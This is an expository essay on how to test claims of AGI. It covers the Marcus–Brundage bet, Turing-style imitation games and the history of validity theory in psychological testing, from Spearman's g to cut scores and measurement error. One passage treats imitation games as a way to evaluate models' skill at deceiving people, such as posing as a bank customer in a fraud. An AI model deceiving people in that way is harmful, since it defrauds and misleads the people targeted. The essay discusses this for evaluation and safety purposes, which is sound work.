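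Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet of this kind in December 2024. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters.
2. Do much the same with a new novel.
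3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
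8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides the outcome and may take months. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robotics.

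They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, but did not explain why they chose eight. By their own account, four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four push the limits of the most proficient people. To reach eight, AI must complete at least two of the hardest four. Hardly any human could do that, so Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched most people at most mental work.

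Judges will again have a lot of discretion, but they will decide whether the screenplay is good, not whether a human wrote it. Knowing when to laugh is the item on the list closest to imitation, because human audiences set the standard for it.

In about January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. That forecast predates OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had put the proof into a form computers can check. The announcement is relevant to both the scientific discovery task and the proof task but settles neither. Two different models did the work, and the bet allows some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus returned to the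 list that month, when the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived.

### The case for keeping imitation tests

Defenders of imitation tests can argue that critics have mostly attacked badly run ones. Manifold's *AGI When?* relies on a "high quality" Turing test and describes it as likely to be extremely difficult to pass without common sense, wide knowledge and human-level reasoning. An expert interrogator with several hours could teach the machine an invented game, ask for a proof and return later to a contradiction in its answers. No fixed exam can cover as much, and a weak system would be much less likely to pass than in the five-minute games.

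Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, went further and dated the arrival of AGI by when a machine could pass an adversarial test against a human in the top 5 per cent who can consult experts. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the human players. But Samotsvety conceded that judges might still be able to identify an AGI as a machine long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. Stricter rules make a pass more convincing, but they also make a failure harder to interpret. The machine still has to hide anything it does too fast or too well, such as knowing as much about Shakespeare as the Loebner contestant did.

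The same experts could mark the answers. They could keep the long interview and the surprise questions, and mark without knowing who wrote each answer, which would protect the machine from prejudice, as Turing wanted. The machine would then have no reason to make deliberate mistakes. This seems a better way to measure general ability in almost every respect, but it makes a less interesting headline and a less clear-cut bet.

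The argument for imitation tests is much stronger when the goal is to measure impersonation. Manifold's description includes "a high level of skill at deception" among the abilities a machine needs to pass. That requirement is a drawback in a test of intelligence, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could pose as a bank's customer or a lonely stranger needs to measure that skill, and marking the answers for quality would not do so.

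Even so, the standard game would need changes. Its judges know that one of the witnesses is a machine, while a fraud target usually gets no warning, so the game may understate the danger. It may also overstate the danger, because a target with money to lose can hang up and call the bank. The evaluator would have to try strong personas, since GPT-4.5 won only half as many games without one. The models in these games are told to pose as human, so a high score is evidence that a model can deceive people when instructed to. To find out whether it deceives people unprompted, the evaluator would have to watch it on tasks where nobody has asked it to pretend.

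## How did psychologists move from tests that look right to tests shown to measure something?

In the 1890s, new students at Columbia College in New York each spent about 45 minutes taking tests in the psychology laboratory. They squeezed a spring to test their grip, crossed out every A on a sheet of 500 capital letters, and named coloured squares as fast as they could. An observer timed their reactions to a sound, measured their heads with calipers, and pressed a rubber tip against each thumb until the student found it unpleasant. The professor in charge, James McKeen Cattell, had taken the idea from the English scientist Francis Galton, who measured people's bodies and senses in his own laboratory.

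Few people today would take these for tests of intelligence, but they looked right to many psychologists of the time. If complicated thinking consists of many simple processes, someone who reacts quickly should also think quickly, and a stopwatch can measure reactions precisely. Wissler (1901), one of Cattell's graduate students, tested this idea in *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests* by comparing the laboratory results with the students' college marks. He used correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and at 1 the two rise together perfectly.

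| What Wissler compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| College marks and reaction time | −0.02 |
| College marks and crossing out A's | −0.09 |
| College marks and naming colours | 0.02 |
| College marks and strength of hand | −0.08 |
| College marks and memory for a passage | 0.19 |
| College marks and gymnasium grade | 0.53 |
| Marks in Latin and marks in Greek | 0.75 |

The gymnasium grade depended mostly on attendance, yet it predicted students' marks far better than any of the mental tests. The quickness tests barely correlated with one another either, and averaging each student's results did not help. Wissler wrote that his findings "lead us to doubt the existence of such a thing as general ability".

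That went too far, because all the students had passed Columbia's entrance examinations, and correlations shrink in a group that has already lost its weakest members. But this can't fully explain the low correlations, since marks in Latin and Greek correlated strongly among the same students. Whatever the laboratory tests measured had very little to do with doing well at college.

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had more success with a scale for schoolchildren, published in 1905. According to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), psychologists first valued the scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without that agreement, they would have discarded it along with reaction time. Unlike Cattell's tests, Binet's scale therefore had a criterion it could have failed to match. But if teachers' opinions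 are the standard, it is hard to see how the test could be better than the teachers.

### One general ability or many?

The British psychologist Charles Spearman came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Wissler in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He argued that errors of measurement make correlations look smaller than they are, and he offered a formula to correct them:

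corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

He tested the formula on target shooting. A man and a woman separately shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52, since neither was a perfect shot. Over repeated rounds, the man's results correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is correct because they had been aiming at the same bands.

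Spearman applied the same reasoning to 24 children at a village school. Their ability to tell apart sounds, lights and weights correlated with ratings of their intelligence at an average of 0.38. The sensory tests correlated with one another at 0.25 and the ratings at 0.55, so the corrected figure again came to about 1. He concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was also what the ratings had in common, and he called it general intelligence. This was a bold conclusion to draw from so few children and so large a correction. At another school, he had to guess the amount of error in his test of musical pitch, and the resulting correction raised the test's correlation with school performance from 0.68 to 0.87.

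His other evidence was a pattern in the correlations themselves. At the second school, where he tested 33 boys, marks in classics correlated with French at 0.83, English at 0.78 and mathematics at 0.70. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, classics also correlated with pitch discrimination at 0.66 and with musical talent at 0.63. The correlations of the other subjects fell in almost the same order. This is what we would expect if the subjects had only one ability in common and each depended on it to a different degree. If *g*ₐ is the correlation of test A with the general factor, and likewise for the other tests, then

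r(A,B) = gₐ × g_b, so r(A,C) / r(B,C) = gₐ / g_b = r(A,D) / r(B,D).

The ratio of test A's correlation with a third test to test B's correlation with it is the same whichever third test we choose. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and treated it as evidence for the general factor, or *g*.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the pattern with dice. He invented ten tests and used the total of a set of dice as a boy's score on each. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five, so no factor was common to all ten. Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives an expected correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to create 36 imaginary boys. Their scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, with an average of 1.04 where a general factor should produce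 1.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and Spearman objected to this in his reply. But Thomson needed only one counterexample to show that the check could not tell a general factor from overlapping smaller ones. In the later chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, he also got the hierarchy from random overlaps. He pressed the point for decades. *A gaggle of g's* describes the dispute as rather one-sided, with Thomson making most of the attacks. He never claimed to have disproved *g*, and in 1916 he called its existence an entirely open question as far as the mathematics went.

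### The Army tests

Psychologists had settled none of this when the United States entered the First World War and the Army began testing recruits in large groups. The designers listed twelve criteria for a good test. The version in the textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* includes validity as a measure of intelligence, along with rapid scoring, economy of time, resistance to coaching and cheating, and "interest and appeal". According to History Matters, the testing gave the young profession new credibility. It also set off a public argument about whether experts could assign a man to his proper place in the Army and, by extension, in life.

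The finding that caused the most alarm was that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Edwin Boring tried to calm people down in his 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He explained that test scores stopped improving in adolescence, and that earlier, less adequate studies had put the age at which this happened too high, at about sixteen. He pointed out that height also stops increasing, so the average adult's "height age" was about twenty. Knowledge and skill presumably kept growing throughout adult life, he added, and the Army had competent surgeons who scored badly on its tests.

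The journalist Walter Lippmann was much harsher in a series of essays. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numerical results make a test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales. People have learned to isolate length, whether in a soldier or a heap of bricks, but they haven't learned to isolate intelligence. In his next essay, *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined a committee of sports experts designing a one-hour test of every man's athletic capacity for his whole career. In *The Abuse Of The Tests*, he accepted that intelligence tests might help schools sort children into classes. But in *The Future For The Tests*, he objected to the claim that they measured hereditary endowment, since the testers' own observations began at age four.

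Lippmann was right to separate using tests to place children in classes from using them to measure inborn ability. A school can check whether children learn well in the classes a test puts them in. In Yerkes's data, immigrants' scores rose with their years in America, which should have made anyone hesitate to treat the scores as measures of inborn ability.

Boring responded to such disputes by letting the tests define measurable intelligence for the time being. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote, meaning this as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition. The remark is a sensible warning against reading too much into a score, but it would be useless as a permanent definition, because no intelligence test could then fail to measure intelligence. A chatbot that passed the Turing test would likewise have "intelligence as the Turing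 test tests it", and we would learn only that it had passed.

Psychologists who chose workers for jobs had a more practical standard. *Procedures in employment psychology* defines validity as the relationship between the measurements and a criterion of success in the occupation, and says that without this relationship the scores "mean nothing in themselves". By this definition, a test's appearance cannot show that it is valid. In 1947, the psychologist Charles Mosier attacked the practice of relying on appearance, which was known as face validity. Newfields (2002), in *Challenging the notion of face validity*, repeats his complaint that the notion is "glib and comforting" to people who lack the time, resources or competence to demonstrate validity in any other way. Mosier added that it also gratifies the ego of an unwary test maker.

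### When no criterion is good enough

Checking a test against a criterion works well when the tester cares about the criterion itself. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, as long as their scores on the task predict who will do the job well. But anxiety has no obvious criterion. Cronbach and Meehl took up this problem after working on testing recommendations for the American Psychological Association, whose committee had introduced the term "construct validity".

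They imagine a test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no further interpretation as a statement about sweat, but it does if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset about failing.

More sweat measurements wouldn't settle whether X measures anxiety, but different kinds of evidence could. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with an anxiety state score higher than people without a diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.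 No single result proves that X measures anxiety, but together they are hard to explain otherwise.

A psychiatrist's rating, like a psychologist's test, is based on only some of the patient's behaviour, so it can't be treated as the true answer. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who takes counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this sign against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. When questioned, the psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easygoing but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter isn't obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots.

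People can come to trust a test more than the criterion that first justified it. They originally judged heat by touch alone. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of heat, but its readings agreed roughly with touch, different observers got the same readings, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Physicists later explained why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch when the two disagree. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists had likewise come to trust the Binet scale over teachers' judgement. If three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for what was holding the child back or distorting the teachers' judgement.

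The comparison between IQ tests and thermometers is slightly too favorable to IQ tests, because physicists had a theory of heat that explained the thermometer, while Spearman and Thomson disagreed about whether general intelligence was one thing.

Cronbach and Meehl called the system of predicted relations around a construct a "nomological network", from the Greek word for law. Some of its laws connect observable things, such as a test score and a rating. Others connect a construct to something observable, such as anxiety to sweaty palms, or to another construct. At least some of the laws must lead to predictions that researchers can check by observation. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so its meaning stays vague while the network is sparse. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this vagueness even for anxiety, and wrote that psychologists would know precisely what anxiety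 is only when they knew all the laws involving it.

Their strangest example is a scale that psychologists developed on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores were also common among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and high school dropouts. Nobody would name any of these groups as the criterion, but clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed most of the results, which suggests that they had a rough theory of what it measured.

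People also have to agree on the network before evidence can persuade them. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, the same findings may convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Gubrud wanted a machine that could run a factory, while the editors of Goertzel's book wanted one that understood itself, so they could have the same argument about any test of AGI.

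### What a failed prediction means

Suppose a theory of paranoia predicts that paranoid patients will show certain signs in the Rorschach inkblot test, and they don't. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. The failed prediction alone does not show which is correct. The test is more likely to be at fault if many different findings already support the theory, but the theory may have to change if the test has an excellent record.

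Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changes the test or the theory to collect fresh data to check the new version. Without that rule, researchers could explain away any result by blaming whichever of the two they liked less. Cronbach and Meehl also held that users need evidence for a test before they can justify basing final decisions on its scores. Until then, users may treat the scores as suggestions to follow up.

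Some of the most useful evidence comes from trying to change the scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people took a test after being told to answer truthfully, or to make themselves look good to an employer. If the scores vary widely with the instructions, we learn less from them about what the person is usually like. Jones and Bergen ran a similar experiment on GPT-4.5 when they removed its persona, and its win rate fell by half. If coaching improves both the test score and schoolwork, the test measures something real, but if it improves only the test score, that counts against the test.

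Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and psychologists can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then perhaps 36 per cent is relevant. The true share of relevant variation would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than simply calling the test "valid".

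### Two traits and two methods

Cronbach and Meehl explained what kind of evidence to look for, but not how much would be enough. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that the criteria a measure has to meet are still unclear. The most practical early answer was a table of correlations. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes it as a method researchers could use, which the idea of a network had not given them.

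Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "yes" to everything. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

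One of their examples uses tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with questions either in words or in pictures:

| | Mechanical, words | Electrical, words | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, words | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, words | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

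The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The correlations between different ways of testing the same knowledge are 0.61 for mechanical and 0.51 for electrical. Both are well above zero, as they should be. Campbell and Fiske called such agreement convergent validity.

The same two figures should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither subject nor format, which are 0.49 and 0.45. They are, although 0.51 is only slightly above 0.49. Ideally, they should also be higher than the correlations between different subjects tested in the same format, but they are not. Mechanical and electrical knowledge correlate at 0.63 in words and 0.64 in pictures. A person's score on the mechanical questions in words therefore predicts their score on the electrical questions in words slightly better than it predicts their score on the mechanical questions in pictures.

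Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method, which can be checked only with three or more traits. These comparisons between traits test for discriminant validity, which requires that a measure of one thing not actually measure something else. Psychologists had already rejected a test of "social intelligence" on these grounds. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, which was lower than their correlations with parts of an ordinary mental test that used the same kinds of task.

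One analyst of the mechanical and electrical data estimated that a general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the systematic variation, the format for about 21 per cent and the subject for about 11 per cent. The general factor might be workshop experience. But Campbell and Fiske pointed out that it might equally come from things all four tests shared, such as multiple-choice questions, machine-read answer sheets and how hard people tried. Anyone who finds a general factor and calls it intelligence faces the same serious problem, and more tests of the same kind would not solve it.

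Most of the published data they found looked worse. In a 1934 study, children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test meant to measure courtesy. The children were probably rating how much they liked each other.

Researchers could apply the same comparison to the Turing test. They would measure reasoning and likeability both in the conversations and by some other method, then see which one the judges' verdicts followed more closely. Style was the most common reason Jones and Bergen's judges gave, and they rated GPT-4o no more human than ELIZA, so it would be surprising if the verdicts followed reasoning more closely than likeability.

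### What remains in dispute

Face validity has survived partly because appearances affect whether people accept a test. The Army's psychologists had good reason to ask for interest and appeal, since a recruit who thinks a test is ridiculous may not try. *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) presents data suggesting that researchers can measure face validity itself reliably, though Newfields thinks it should concern people who market tests more than people who develop them. A test of AGI that looks absurd probably won't settle any public argument, however good the evidence behind it, but a test that looks sensible still needs that evidence. Even evidence that a test measures its construct doesn't justify every use of the scores, a problem that later theorists such as Samuel Messick and Michael Kane took further.

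The argument over *g* has not ended either. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that human abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, and that more specific abilities improve predictions about people's lives. This is much stronger support than Spearman had from his few dozen schoolchildren, but the consensus does not extend to what produces this hierarchy. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn returned to Thomson's idea that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental components, or "bonds". Han van der Maas and colleagues had proposed another explanation in 2006, in which separate abilities help one another develop during childhood.

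An employer who only wants a prediction can use the total score without deciding between these theories. The choice matters more to anyone who wants to apply the score to a different kind of mind, such as a language model. If human abilities correlate because each one helps the others develop during childhood, a machine that didn't develop that way might be excellent at some and very poor at others.

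## What must a test and its pass mark show today?

Psychologists traditionally divided validity into three types. A test had content validity if experts found its questions relevant to the subject, criterion validity if its scores correlated with an outcome such as job performance, and construct validity if its scores fitted a theory in the way Cronbach and Meehl described. Developers could show whichever type was easiest and stop there. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the American testing organisation ETS argued that validity is a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score and what they do about it. In his view, expert approval and a good correlation are only evidence for that judgement.

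Messick used "score" to mean any summary of consistent behaviour, including ratings, portfolios of work and measures of objects or institutions. A judge's verdict in the Turing test is a score in this sense, and so is a board's finding that a system has reached AGI.

Much of this view is now in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and NCME publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, and in June 2024 AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who would revise it. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revision for 10 April, and AERA and NCME were still asking members to comment on major changes.

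### How a score can mislead

Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, which means the test is too narrow. APA's *Validity*, the first chapter of the *Standards*, gives the example of an anxiety test that measures only physical reactions and leaves out emotions and thoughts. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which means something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a science exam because its prose is difficult, or too easy, as when a pianist has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exam. The pianist will get a high mark that reflects very little sight-reading, and a language model whose training data contained the exam questions is in the same position.

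According to Messick, both threats affect every test to some degree. They are severe in the Turing test, since few judges asked about knowledge or reasoning and giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate.

Whether an influence on a test score is irrelevant depends on the construct. The ability to explain mathematical ideas may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers have defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it. Similarly, charm is irrelevant if AGI means the ability to reason, but a machine that had to replace a salesman would need some. People who haven't decided what they mean by AGI therefore can't say which influences on a score they should remove.

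### Whether consequences belong

Messick's most disputed step was to make the consequences of testing part of validity. He thought that judging how well a test works requires looking at what happens when people use it. But he held that a bad outcome counts against validity only when it comes from one of the two threats.

APA applies this to an employer whose test leads to different hiring rates for two groups. The difference counts against the interpretation of the scores if the employer gives a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy, but not if the groups differ in skills the job requires. An employer might also drop a personality test because applicants find it intrusive, even though it predicts performance well. That could be sensible, but it would not show that the predictions were wrong.

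Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it for a particular purpose. He wants a separate justification for each. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, replies that developers always design a test for a purpose, so researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. She also thinks Messick's four-part table of validity was a mistake, because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together.

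The outcome of this argument matters little for a test of AGI, because Cizek would still require someone to defend the use of the score and would only give that defence a different name.

### From an answer to a decision

Messick's account makes almost everything about a test relevant, which leaves a tester wondering where to start. Michael Kane's answer was to write out the claims that lead from a person's performance to a decision, and then check each one. One of his examples was a test that places students in either calculus or remedial algebra. If a student scores 72 and the college puts her in calculus, it has made four inferences:

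- Scoring: the markers turned her answers into the right number.
- Generalisation: she would do about as well on other algebra questions that the test could have asked.
- Extrapolation: she can also handle algebra outside the test, when it comes up in a calculus course.
- Decision: she should therefore take calculus.

Each inference needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments* lists rater training as evidence for scoring, task sampling as evidence for generalisation, and a realistic test setting as evidence for extrapolation. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015) explains that generalisation and extrapolation are separate because a syllabus limits the questions an examiner could reasonably have set, while people who rely on the result usually care about competence beyond the syllabus.

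A decision based on test scores can be wrong even if every step before it is right. APA describes a school district that tests children for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may correctly predict who will do well in kindergarten, but the low scorers may be the ones who would gain most from going. If the district claims that its policy is best for the children, it needs to show that low scorers are better off elsewhere.

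The Turing test first runs into trouble at generalisation, because GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt passed with one group of judges and failed with the other. Extrapolation is a bigger problem, since it requires inferring the ability to do most mental work from five minutes of small talk. Strong evidence that the judges' votes were counted correctly would not support that inference.

Messick liked Kane's approach but warned that the argument might leave something out. In the placement example, he thought Kane had not examined the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, show that using a total can change whether a student passes. A student scores 20 in geometry, where the cut score is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. She fails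 if she must pass each subject separately, but passes if the school adds the scores, because her total of 56 is exactly what she needs.

In many school subjects, it is reasonable to add the scores from different parts of a test, and a longer combined test is also more reliable. But a person who reads English very well may still be unable to speak it, so Zieky and Perie think that a high reading score should not make up for a low speaking score. A developer who averages a model's scores in mathematics, planning and learning assumes that excelling at one can make up for incompetence at another. The developer needs to justify that assumption, because it is a claim about what AGI is.

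### Five sources of evidence

The 2014 *Standards* sort evidence for validity into five kinds. APA stresses that these are not five types of validity, and that a tester doesn't need all of them in every case. The last column below shows how little support the San Diego games provide for treating a pass as evidence of general intelligence.

| Source of evidence | What researchers check | The San Diego games |
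|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the tasks represent the construct | Few games included questions about knowledge or reasoning |
| Response processes | Whether test-takers and judges work in the way the interpretation assumes | Judges cited linguistic style most often |
| Internal structure | Whether parts of the test relate to one another as the theory predicts | Each game gave one verdict, so there were no parts to compare |
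| Relations to other variables | Whether scores fit with other measures and outcomes | GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA |
| Consequences | Whether using the scores has the promised effects, and whether any harm comes from a fault in the test | No decision depended on the result |

Evidence about response processes is especially useful when people do the scoring. An examiner who marks an essay for its content should not give extra marks for neat handwriting, and researchers can check whether examiners do. Jones and Bergen collected this kind of evidence when they recorded the judges' reasons.

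The *Standards* also require a test's developer to support the interpretations it recommends, and anyone who uses a score in a new way to justify that use. A company that treats a mathematics benchmark result as a sign of AGI therefore can't rely on the benchmark's reputation as a test of mathematics. Higher stakes may call for stronger evidence.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat exists and makes mercury expand. They complained that other theorists concentrated on meaning and correlation instead of asking what exists and what it causes.

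Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had earlier taken a different approach in *Validity and Truth*. They called a test valid if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true, and argued that its truth depends on which theory of measurement one adopts. Borsboom wrote in his dissertation that he no longer accepted the paper's conclusion.

Messick considers validity a judgement about evidence, so it can change when new evidence arrives. On the causal account, validity is a fact about the test, whatever the evidence. A thermometer would be valid even before anyone had checked it, and a bad test would still be invalid even if many studies supported it.

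The causal account gives a clear reason to doubt the Turing test, because judges did not take GPT-4o for human more often than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o is far more capable. The effect of GPT-4.5's persona is a less decisive reason, because intelligence might still be one of several causes of a score.

It is harder to say whether AGI itself could meet the first condition. Thomson used dice to show that scores can look as if one general factor lies behind them when none does. If "AGI" is only a name for being good at many things, it isn't a separate cause of the scores. But fitness to drive is also a mixture, of eyesight, judgement and knowledge of the rules, and that doesn't make driving tests pointless. The causal condition seems too strict for a contract that only lists the abilities it requires, but it is fair to demand it of someone who claims that a test has detected a single general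 intelligence in a machine.

### How people set a pass mark

Kane distinguished a performance standard, which is the level of ability just good enough for some purpose, from a passing score, which is the number that represents that level on a particular test. The best-known way to translate a performance standard into a passing score is a method William Angoff described in 1971.

The organisers choose judges who know the subject and the people taking the test. The judges agree on a description of a borderline test-taker, whose skills are only just sufficient. For each question, every judge then estimates the probability that such a person would answer correctly. If a judge expects eight out of ten borderline test-takers to get a question right, she writes 0.8. The sum of her estimates is the score she expects a borderline test-taker to get, and the average of the judges' sums is the cut score.

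Suppose three judges do this for a test of 100 questions, and their estimates add up to 64, 70 and 76. The cut score is

(64 + 70 + 76) / 3 = 70.

For a real panel, Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges, who should practise first and may discuss and revise their estimates. They calculate that setting standards in reading and mathematics for six school grades would take 312 days of judges' time. They also want judges to see how real students performed, because it is hard to guess what an imaginary student would do. No physical education teacher requires a three-minute mile, because even a demanding standard depends on what people can do.

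A panel on AGI could not make that check. Teachers have taught many borderline students, but there is no system that everyone agrees is only just an AGI. The judges would have to imagine one, and their estimates would mostly reflect their own definitions of AGI.

More judges and better training can make a pass mark more consistent, but they cannot reveal a correct one. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) explain that a panel turns a policy about what is good enough into a point on the scale, rather than finding an existing boundary between two groups. The panel usually only recommends a number, which a body such as a state board of education or a medical board can accept, change or reject.

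That body has to decide which mistake is worse. A higher cut score fails more people who deserve to pass, while a lower one passes more who deserve to fail. For airline pilots, the choice is easy. For schoolchildren, Zieky and Perie consider it a value judgment that data cannot settle. They add that if one of the mistakes does no harm, nobody needs a cut score. Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards*, accepts that licensing requires a pass mark but argues that many other uses of tests do not. A contract that grants a right when AGI arrives needs a pass mark, but a report on AI progress can publish the scores without one.

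A round-number pass mark takes less work to set, but it might be a very high standard or a very low one, depending on how hard the questions are. An expert for FSBPT, a federation of American boards that license physical therapists, makes this point about a board that would rather keep its 70 per cent pass mark than pay for a proper study. The same uncertainty applies to the 75 and 90 per cent marks in Metaculus's question about general AI.

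### What a score of 72 shows

A student who scores 72 when the pass mark is 70 has passed, but she might have scored 68 on another day. APA's *Reliability*, the second chapter of the *Standards*, defines her true score as the average she would get if she could take the test an unlimited number of times without learning from it. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single score and the true score.

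If the standard error is 4, her score is half a standard error above the cut:

(72 − 70) / 4 = 0.5.

About 69 per cent of a normal curve lies below that point, so we can be about 69 per cent confident that her true score is at least 70. This calculation assumes that:

- errors near the cut score follow a normal curve, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 4;
- before the test, we had no reason to think some true scores likelier than others;
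- the cut score is exactly 70.

The second assumption is often false. Suppose she comes from a group whose true scores follow a normal curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 8. High scores in that group are more likely to include some luck, so the best estimate of her true score falls to 69.6. The chance that it is at least 70 falls to about 46 per cent, which means she has passed with a true score that is probably below the pass mark. For this reason, APA warns that nobody can turn a standard error into a percentage of correct decisions without strong assumptions.

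The third assumption hides how much the cut score depends on the judges. Without the judge who arrived at 76, the cut score would have been 67, and with the other assumptions unchanged we could be 89 per cent confident that her true score was high enough to pass. Without the judge who arrived at 64, the cut score would have been 73, and she would have failed despite a 40 per cent chance that her true score was high enough. A panel of three exaggerates the problem, but the ordinary standard error leaves out disagreement about the cut score however many judges there are.

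Repeated attempts make an undeserved pass more likely. A student whose true score is 66 has about a 16 per cent chance of reaching a pass mark of 70 on one attempt. If she takes five equivalent tests and keeps the best result, her chance of passing rises to about 58 per cent. A developer who runs a model five times and publishes only the highest score gets the same advantage.

The *Standards* call for the standard error near each cut score, and for an estimate of how many people would get the same result twice. On the original three assumptions, our student would have about a 64 per cent chance of passing a second, equivalent test. The decision-maker can then choose how much doubt to accept. If passing the wrong person would be dangerous, the examiners could demand 95 per cent confidence, which would require a score of about 77. If a true score of 70 meant that an AI system was dangerous,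 they should instead be cautious about clearing systems that score below 70, because a system that scored 65 would still have about an 11 per cent chance of a true score of 70 or more.

We can't tell from these percentages whether the test measures the right thing. A mistake in the answer key affects everyone the same way each time, so it doesn't show up in the standard error.

### The six validity questions

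Anyone who wants to treat a score as proof of AGI, or of any other level of ability, should be able to answer six questions.

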